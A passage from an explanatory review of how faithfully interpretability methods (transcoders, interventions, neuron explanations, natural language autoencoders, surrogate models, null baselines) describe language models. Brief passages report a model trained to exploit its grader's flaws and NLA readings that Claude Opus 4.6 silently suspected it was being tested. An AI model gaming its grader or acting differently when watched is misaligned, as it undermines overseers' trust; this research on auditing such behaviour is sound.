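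They then divided the transcoder's features into those whose weights closely resemble a single neuron's and the rest. The neuron-like features on their own also scored about 0.3, while the others scored about 0.05. The weak effects that Olah describes might keep even a perfect transcoder's score well below 1, but they don't explain why most kinds of feature add so little to the match.

A different check is to train the transcoder again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features with a close match in the other run:

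| Features in transcoder | Features that recurred | Their share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The MLP was the same each time, so features that don't recur depend partly on chance in training. Increasing the number of features from 32,000 to a million added only about 12,000 that recurred. Roughly half to three-quarters of the recurring features resembled single neurons.

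Recurrence across runs does not prove faithfulness either. Olah's memorising feature would probably reappear in every run as long as the training data kept repeating the same list.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step between layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, demonstrates this on a tiny network whose method is known exactly, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes

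(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If d is true and c is false, h is 1. If both e and h are 1, i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the whole expression is true. If only one XOR holds, i = 1 − 1 = 0.

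The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

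An intervention shows the difference. If e is set to 0 after the first layer, on the input for which e and h are both 1, i falls from 1 to 0 in the network. It should stay at 1 in the transcoder, which computes the answer directly from the first-layer features. Separate transcoders for each layer did better, and the one for the second layer read only e, f, g and h, as the real unit does.

### Why does the sparsity penalty favour skipping?

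In a cross-layer transcoder, an active feature can write to later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty simply counts active features, writing to more layers doesn't increase it at all. Anthropic's penalty also depends on the size of a feature's outgoing weights, but it measures them together as a single vector, so a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of N layers has a combined size of √N. Writing to four layers therefore counts as 2, whereas four separate features would count as 4, before the tanh function levels off the penalty. Training optimizes for accuracy and sparsity, neither of which depends on keeping the intermediate step.

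The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's weights separately, which would remove the reduction in the penalty. Someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 reported that active features were spread across the layers much as before.

With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is easy to build. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete table, which might force a transcoder to keep more of the real steps. The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits:

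- **GPT-2 small:** the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In separate transcoders trained jointly on the same model, the numbers were similar from layer to layer.
- **Gemma 2 2B:** across several dozen prompts, nearly all of the influence on the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, every layer contributed about equally. The two kinds came from different projects, so other differences in training could also play a part.

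Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open cross-layer transcoders: the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that the model really builds up over several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". Separate transcoders suggest that general features for lists of present-tense verbs help produce this word, alongside some recall of the licence. Turning those features down made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph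 suggests that the model only recalls the licence. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder might be right in this case and that the separate transcoders might show a step that the model doesn't take.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that a faithful surrogate should pass such a test but replied that passing wouldn't be enough, because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly using different methods, such as repeated addition and the method children learn at school. The reader didn't dispute the definition of faithfulness but still cared only about wrong predictions.

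Matching a model's outputs is the right standard for a replacement used to forecast what the model will do. It is too weak for finding out whether the model works out an answer or recalls it. A lookup table that predicted every output correctly would suggest recall even if the model had worked the answers out.

Some of a replacement model's shortcuts are fairly harmless. Many models seem to amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one feature, which helps explain why its paths are shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* reports that the graph from separate transcoders for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer.

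But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this reinforcement. Anthropic's researchers say that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

Blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one is one way to tell amplification from a real intermediate step. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only repeats the same information, but break, as it does in the XOR network, if the later layer turns that information into something new.

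### Testing replacement models with interventions

Anthropic's researchers tested whether attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions in the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, measured the changes in later features, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects when ablated.

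Part of that agreement is almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. The researchers hold attention fixed, so A's direct effect on B is nearly certain to match the graph. The real test is whether C changes too. The 0.72 combines direct and knock-on effects, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict the knock-on ones. It also doesn't measure whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

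A broader test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which match exactly before any change, then compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is perfect and predicting no shift would score 1. The similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of change and the layer.

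The two averages are consistent, since two shifts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, however well their sizes match. Most of the error at this point therefore comes from the difference in the shifts' directions.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is partly because the local model holds the rescaling factors fixed.

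Separate transcoders had cosine scores similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones, errors built up slightly faster over several layers. This test therefore gives no clear reason to think cross-layer transcoders are less faithful overall, even though they can skip steps.

The researchers' case studies look more successful, but they test less precise predictions. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which features affect the last digit but did not fully predict how.

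In such studies, the researchers usually changed several related features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero, because switching them off had too little effect. They concluded that their circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

### Can an intervention itself mislead?

A surrogate can pass an intervention test even when the model doesn't work as the surrogate suggests. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that swap an intermediate value between two inputs. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a 1, as it must for 27 + 64 = 91 but not for 18 + 11 = 29. If researchers run it on 27 + 64 but insert the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, the answer should fall to 81.

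Researchers don't know in advance where a model stores the carry, so they search for a direction in its activations that makes such swaps work. The search can succeed by combining a direction that differs between the two inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

For example, one neuron in a made-up model is −1 in sentences about a man and 1 in sentences about a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The model writes "are" if a separate signal is above 0 and "is" otherwise. That signal is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

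Suppose the search picks the direction halfway between the neuron and the verb signal. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both the neuron's value and the verb signal by 1. The verb signal goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but this result seems to show that it does.

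Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear search can find one whenever a direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another direction steers the output, even if the two directions are at right angles. Under stricter conditions, the same holds for searches limited to rotations, which researchers usually use.

They also found parasite features in real models. In Pythia 1B, a search only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a direction through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. That explanation is implausible, but their other example is more believable. The MIB benchmark proposes a carry feature for two-digit addition, and the same kind of search found one in Llama 3.1 8B that responded well to swaps.

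Three further checks suggest that this carry feature is also a parasite:

- The direction that separated carrying from not carrying was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the singular or plural subject that determines a verb, the two directions could line up.
- The researchers could use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.
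- Removing the two dimensions the search had found left the model right on 98.8% of additions, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing two random dimensions made no difference on average.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may also have a carry feature that a linear search can't find.

Researchers had already disagreed about a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work through directions the model normally leaves unused, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions doesn't necessarily make an intervention unfaithful. Sutter and colleagues object more specifically to linking two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. They conclude that a faithful feature must behave correctly under intervention, but that behaving correctly isn't enough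 to show that it is faithful.

### Do small models plan their rhymes?

The best-known intervention on a replacement model's features provided evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Anthropic's researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and injecting a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Across 25 poems, injecting a different word's feature made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

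In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the same kind of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, cross-layer transcoder and rhyme. In every combination, the intervention worked at a single position, as it had in Claude. But that position was right before the rhyming word or one token earlier, never the line break. The effect was strong enough in only two combinations to change what the models wrote.

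The features that Jacopin suppressed and injected were all inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so there was no active plan to suppress. Instead, the intervention pushed the next word towards a particular rhyme. Random features also had their largest effect at that position, but it was much weaker.

These tests left the models only the last word to write, so there was little to plan. Jacopin therefore also intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one Gemma 2 2B set-up, the injected word "around" was the first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about." The rhyme at the end was still the one the poem required.

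Jacopin's planned measure of success nearly obscured this result. It was the number of lines ending in the same rhyme group as "around", which rose from 21 to 38. But many of those lines contained "around" because the intervention had inserted it. Among lines without the word, the number fell from 17 to 0.

Jacopin had searched for features by their outputs instead of tracing them back from a finished rhyme, as Anthropic did, and might have missed the ones that carry a plan. The last experiment therefore used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which called for a different rhyme in each. Replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

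The negative result covers only small models, and this last experiment tested only one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports rhyme planning in Qwen 3 models and argues that the planning grows stronger with model size. Jacopin likewise treats the negative result as a limit on where the finding holds, not as evidence against planning in Claude. Still, the small models had a single effective position, as Claude did, but showed no sign of the planning that made that pattern interesting. Replacing activations directly needs no transcoder, so researchers could use it on larger open models to find the smallest one that plans its rhymes at the line break.

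## Can a written description or another language model stand in for the model being explained?

Both can to some extent, but shared knowledge of the correct answers can make either one look more faithful than it is.

Rules, circuits and replacement models produce an answer for any input, but someone has to apply a written description, such as "this neuron responds to the names of cities", before it can be tested. Researchers therefore measure a description's fidelity by *simulation*. A person or a language model reads the description and predicts what the target model, or some part of it, will do, and the researchers compare those predictions with what it actually does.

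### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this procedure at OpenAI. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
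3. A program scores how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

One way to score the match is correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated numbers. In this made-up example, the neuron responds to cities in general:

| | She | flew | from | Toronto | to | Paris | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | |
| Simulated from "Canadian cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
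| Simulated from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |

More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later extended this kind of labelling from neurons to features.

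A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations in two stricter ways. One test checked whether a neuron activates on every phrase that refers to the concept and on nothing else. The other intervened on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

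### When the simulator already knows the answer

Without the description, GPT-4 can't easily predict when a particular neuron in GPT-2 is active. But when the task is to predict a model's answers, a capable simulator can often work out the correct answer itself and predict that the model will give it.

Suppose a model names the capitals of 100 countries and gets 80 right. Most of its mistakes are like answering "Sydney" for Australia. A simulator that knows every capital tries to predict the model's answers:

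| What the simulator reads | Matches on 80 correct answers | Matches on 20 mistakes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions only | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Also "the model recalls capitals from memory" | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Also "the model sometimes names a more famous city" | 76 | 15 | 91% |

The first description has a fidelity of 80%, but the simulator scores just as well without it. The control is therefore to rerun the simulation without the description and measure how much the score falls. The second description raises the score by 11 points, all from inputs the model gets wrong.

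*Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes this control in a test of tools that describe a model's activations in words. A predictor, which is itself a language model, reads a transcript from the target model and estimates the probability that a claim about how the target would respond to a changed prompt is true. The claim might be that the target would have refused if the user hadn't mentioned being a nurse. One predictor sees only the transcript, while others can also call a tool up to five times to get descriptions of the target's activations.

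*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which such tools did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour beyond what its written reasoning already allowed. The descriptions could still have been true, because a true description doesn't improve predictions if the written reasoning already contains the same information.

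A second control leaves out the activations instead of the description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined language models that answer questions about a target model's activations. On some tasks, these models did as well with only the target's input as they did with its activations. High scores on those tasks therefore don't show that a description contains anything learned from inside the target.

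### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns activations into text and back again. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models from two modified copies of each model:

- The *verbaliser* receives the activations from one layer at one token, in place of an ordinary word, and writes four or five short passages about them.
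- The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activations.

Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction more accurate. The score, which is also used for sparse autoencoders, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructor reproduces.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught them to imitate Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. The NLAs then reproduced 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

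A text can get a high reconstruction score without being true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could have learned a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the passages, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in NLA explanations. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. They therefore recommend reading NLAs for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and checking conclusions by other methods. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details.

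In one such check, the researchers intervened on the rhyme about the carrot. The NLA's text for Opus 4.6 at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to mention "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

NLAs also helped audit a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. Automated auditors with an NLA could find this root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

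Other tests measured whether a reader could use the NLA's text to recover facts about the input or predict the model's behaviour. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all these tests. The scores are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA reveals more than the input does.

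### Do these descriptions explain activations or only identify them?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations. Suppose a natural language autoencoder describes a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activations. Deleting the second, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstruction.

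Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something similar by deleting individual claims. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The first result could suggest that the score favours truth, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input, so the test did not cover claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

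Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model wrote, which suggests that the words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The score would have been just as high for any other word that led to the same activations, even a word that misdescribed them.

The disagreement matters most for claims that nobody can check against the input. According to the NLAs, Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Such readings became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

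Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded in May that their objective doesn't ensure faithful explanations, and they backed each case study with other evidence. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, but point out that independent evidence is hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, which are what auditors most want to detect. They propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of each description separately, and testing a sample of the explanatory claims by intervention. They would also require stronger evidence where a mistake would be more serious.

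### How well do reconstruction scores track the truth?

Experiments support the argument, at least for claims about the input. In the most direct one, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. One started from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements:

| Starting summaries | Variation reproduced | Plausible claims after training |
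|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Mostly false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one of them makes hardly any plausible claims. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the input, still reproduced 67% of the variation in the activations.

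*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Reversing some false claims also makes it worse, so a claim that improves the score may still be false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to choose between descriptions of the same activations. The reconstructor picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by a single false claim, it picked correctly 60.2% of the time across 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original description was true, which the other studies give reason to doubt.

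Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, score usefulness and truth separately. To measure usefulness, a language model that can't see the input answers questions from the description alone. It then answers again using the description of a very similar text. If the input is "Alice lent Bob a book", the similar text might be "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question "Who lent the book?" The score is

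log(p(correct answer | right description) / p(correct answer | description of the similar text))

A description that says only that someone lent a book scores zero. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with the right description and 0.3 with the other, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. This test is stricter than comparing against no description, because it also removes credit for getting the general subject right.

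Early in training, averages on this score rose from a range of 0.6 to 1.1 to a range of 1.2 to 2.4, so the NLAs were learning specific facts about their inputs. But as reconstruction improved further, the rate of false or unsupported claims also rose, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models.

Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A reader chose the input's real continuation from ten options using only the description, and another model checked each claim against the input:

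| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be very useful for one purpose even if most of its claims are wrong. A rough idea of the subject and the last few words may be enough to recognise a continuation. Some claims that the input doesn't support could still be true of the model, which might be representing something the input doesn't mention, but checking against the input can't confirm that.

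### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Outsiders who study an open model in place of a closed one assume that the two work similarly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested that assumption on eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. They had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 models because the probabilities of those models' answers aren't available.

Their main test was BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages that a model answers with "true" or "false". For each of 3,270 questions, they recorded the model's *log-odds*:

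ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

The log-odds equal the logit difference between "true" and "false", the measure used for circuits. They are further from zero when the model is more confident. The researchers then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured the change in the log-odds, which they call the sentence's *attribution*. If the log-odds are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without a certain sentence, that sentence's attribution is 2.

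They define two kinds of fidelity as squared correlations between the surrogate S and the target T:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

Here Δℓ is the attribution. Prediction fidelity measures whether the models favour the same answers with similar relative confidence, and attribution fidelity measures whether the same sentences influence their answers. Each is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

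Across all 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Prediction fidelity was higher in every pair. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. The ordering was similar on three other sets of tasks (logical inference, ambiguous pronouns and reading comprehension). These results suggest that models often reach the same answers for different reasons, but part of the gap comes from how the two scores treat correct answers.

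### How much of the agreement comes from shared correct answers?

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent, and correct answers inflate prediction fidelity in a similar way. Suppose two models answer eight questions, and all their answers are right:

| | Four questions whose answer is "true" | Four questions whose answer is "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's log-odds | 4, 4, 6, 6 | −4, −4, −6, −6 |
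| Model B's log-odds | 4, 6, 4, 6 | −4, −6, −4, −6 |

Among the "true" questions, model A's confidence doesn't help predict model B's, so r² is 0, and the same holds among the "false" questions. Yet r² over all eight questions is 0.92, because both models give positive numbers to one group and negative numbers to the other.

Real models show a milder version of this. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 on all questions but only 0.42 on those whose answer is "true" and 0.35 on those whose answer is "false". The medians over all pairs were:

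| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Separating the questions by their correct answer lowers prediction fidelity almost to the level of attribution fidelity. Attribution fidelity hardly changes because each attribution compares a model with itself on the same question, which cancels the general difference between "true" and "false" questions.

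The order reverses among questions that both models answer correctly. Within each group of answers, attribution fidelity was higher in at least 52 of the 55 pairs. Keeping only correct answers restricts the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation, so the reversal doesn't prove that models' reasons match more closely than their answers. The Meta researchers present it as a diagnostic to report alongside the overall scores.

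Overall prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that scored higher on it also tended to score higher on attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94). But it doesn't show how far to trust the chosen surrogate's explanations. Between open and closed models, the median attribution fidelity was only 0.404, so most of the variation in what swayed the closed model was unexplained.

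### Which measurements carry over from one model to another?

Attention is similar in all the models. Among the open models, the median r² for average attention to each sentence was 0.904. This makes attention look like a more promising way to compare models, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

Attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence pushes the model towards "true" or "false". It predicted the size of a sentence's effect somewhat better, explaining about 20% of the variation, but this was partly because the question receives a lot of attention and has a large effect. For sentences in the passage alone, attention explained about 14%. Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and use them differently.

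A surrogate's own attributions helped show where it could be trusted, but its confidence in its answers did not. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most strongly on a single sentence, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question worked 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Someone without access to GPT-4o could use the strength of this dependence to decide which of Qwen's explanations to rely on.

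Two models that respond alike to one kind of change may respond differently to another. On a logical inference task, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but rewriting their instructions changed their answers in nearly unrelated ways. An auditor who wants to know how a closed model responds to new instructions should therefore test the surrogate with new instructions rather than by deleting sentences.

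Attribution fidelity compares only outputs, so it can't show that two models share a mechanism. A researcher who finds a circuit in Llama would need access to GPT-4o's activations to check whether GPT-4o has it too.

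## What should a fidelity score be compared with?

Researchers should compare a fidelity score with the score the same method gets when there is nothing to explain, called the *null baseline*. Suppose an analyst writes one rule for each of the bank's ten applicants. The rules match the network on all ten, but rules written this way would match ten coin tosses just as well. Testing on new applicants solves that problem, but agreement can still be high just because the rules and the network are both accurate or because one answer is very common. If the network approves 90% of applicants, the single rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 90%.

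### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT, after replacing its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. But a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict something from another model's activations, predicted the sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

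The probe's success is not a coincidence. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". The fair comparison is therefore with random networks, not with guessing. If researchers run the same method on B randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

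With 20 random networks the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough.

The paper applies this test to three probes, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment:** every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers beat the random networks.
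- **Geography:** a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M. It had an R² of about 0.45 on the *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. After random layers this fell to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

Much of the information was already in the embeddings, so these results show that the other layers may not have computed it, not that they lack it.

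Different null baselines answer different questions:

| Null baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the score depend on anything the model learned? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Shuffled answers | Could the surrogate fit answers unrelated to the inputs? |
| A meaningless task | Could the method explain behaviour the model doesn't have? |

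Drori's nonsense pronoun task is an example of the last kind. The choice of null baseline matters because some are too easy or too hard to match. A bank network with random weights might approve everyone, so a single rule would have perfect fidelity to it. That wouldn't make 90% fidelity to the real network a poor result.

### Explanations as answers to a set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate model that someone has estimated from limited data. Three choices define what counts as a good one:

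- a set of questions about the model, with a weight for each;
- a class of admissible explanations, such as circuits or short rule lists;
- a measure of the discrepancy between two answers.

The error of a surrogate is then

L(surrogate) = average of D(model's answer, surrogate's answer)

where D is the discrepancy and the average runs over the questions. For the bank, the questions are "what does the network decide about this applicant?", the admissible explanations are lists of at most three rules, and D is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. With those choices, L is simply 1 minus fidelity. With KL divergence as D, it becomes the graded measure that researchers use for language models. The questions can also concern interventions, such as "what would the network decide if this unit were switched off?"

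Accuracy doesn't fit this formula, because the correct decision about an applicant is not a fact about the network. Testing the rules on a million applicants would give a very precise accuracy score, but the score would still measure how well the rules decide loan applications.

In the paper's terms, using accuracy alone as evidence about the network is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Such a mismatch is one of four ways in which an explanation can fail:

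- **Estimation error:** the score would change with different data or a different random start. TREPAN's agreement on errors for promoters, for example, rested on only 44 mistakes.
- **Misspecification:** even the best admissible surrogate fits badly. Three rules may be too few for a complicated network.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible surrogates fit equally well, as the rules about age and credit history did.
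- **Mismatch:** the score measures something other than what the claim is about.

More data reduces estimation error, and comparing with a null baseline reveals many mismatches. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

### Do sparse autoencoders find features in random transformers?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A language model described each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature.

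In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, and the dictionaries reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. The gap between random and trained models narrowed as models grew. Scores fell to near chance only in a control in which every occurrence of a word got new random numbers.

One possible reason is that multiplying by random weights preserves sparse structure. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random linear layer W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few concepts are active, so a dictionary can still find them. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks can also make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

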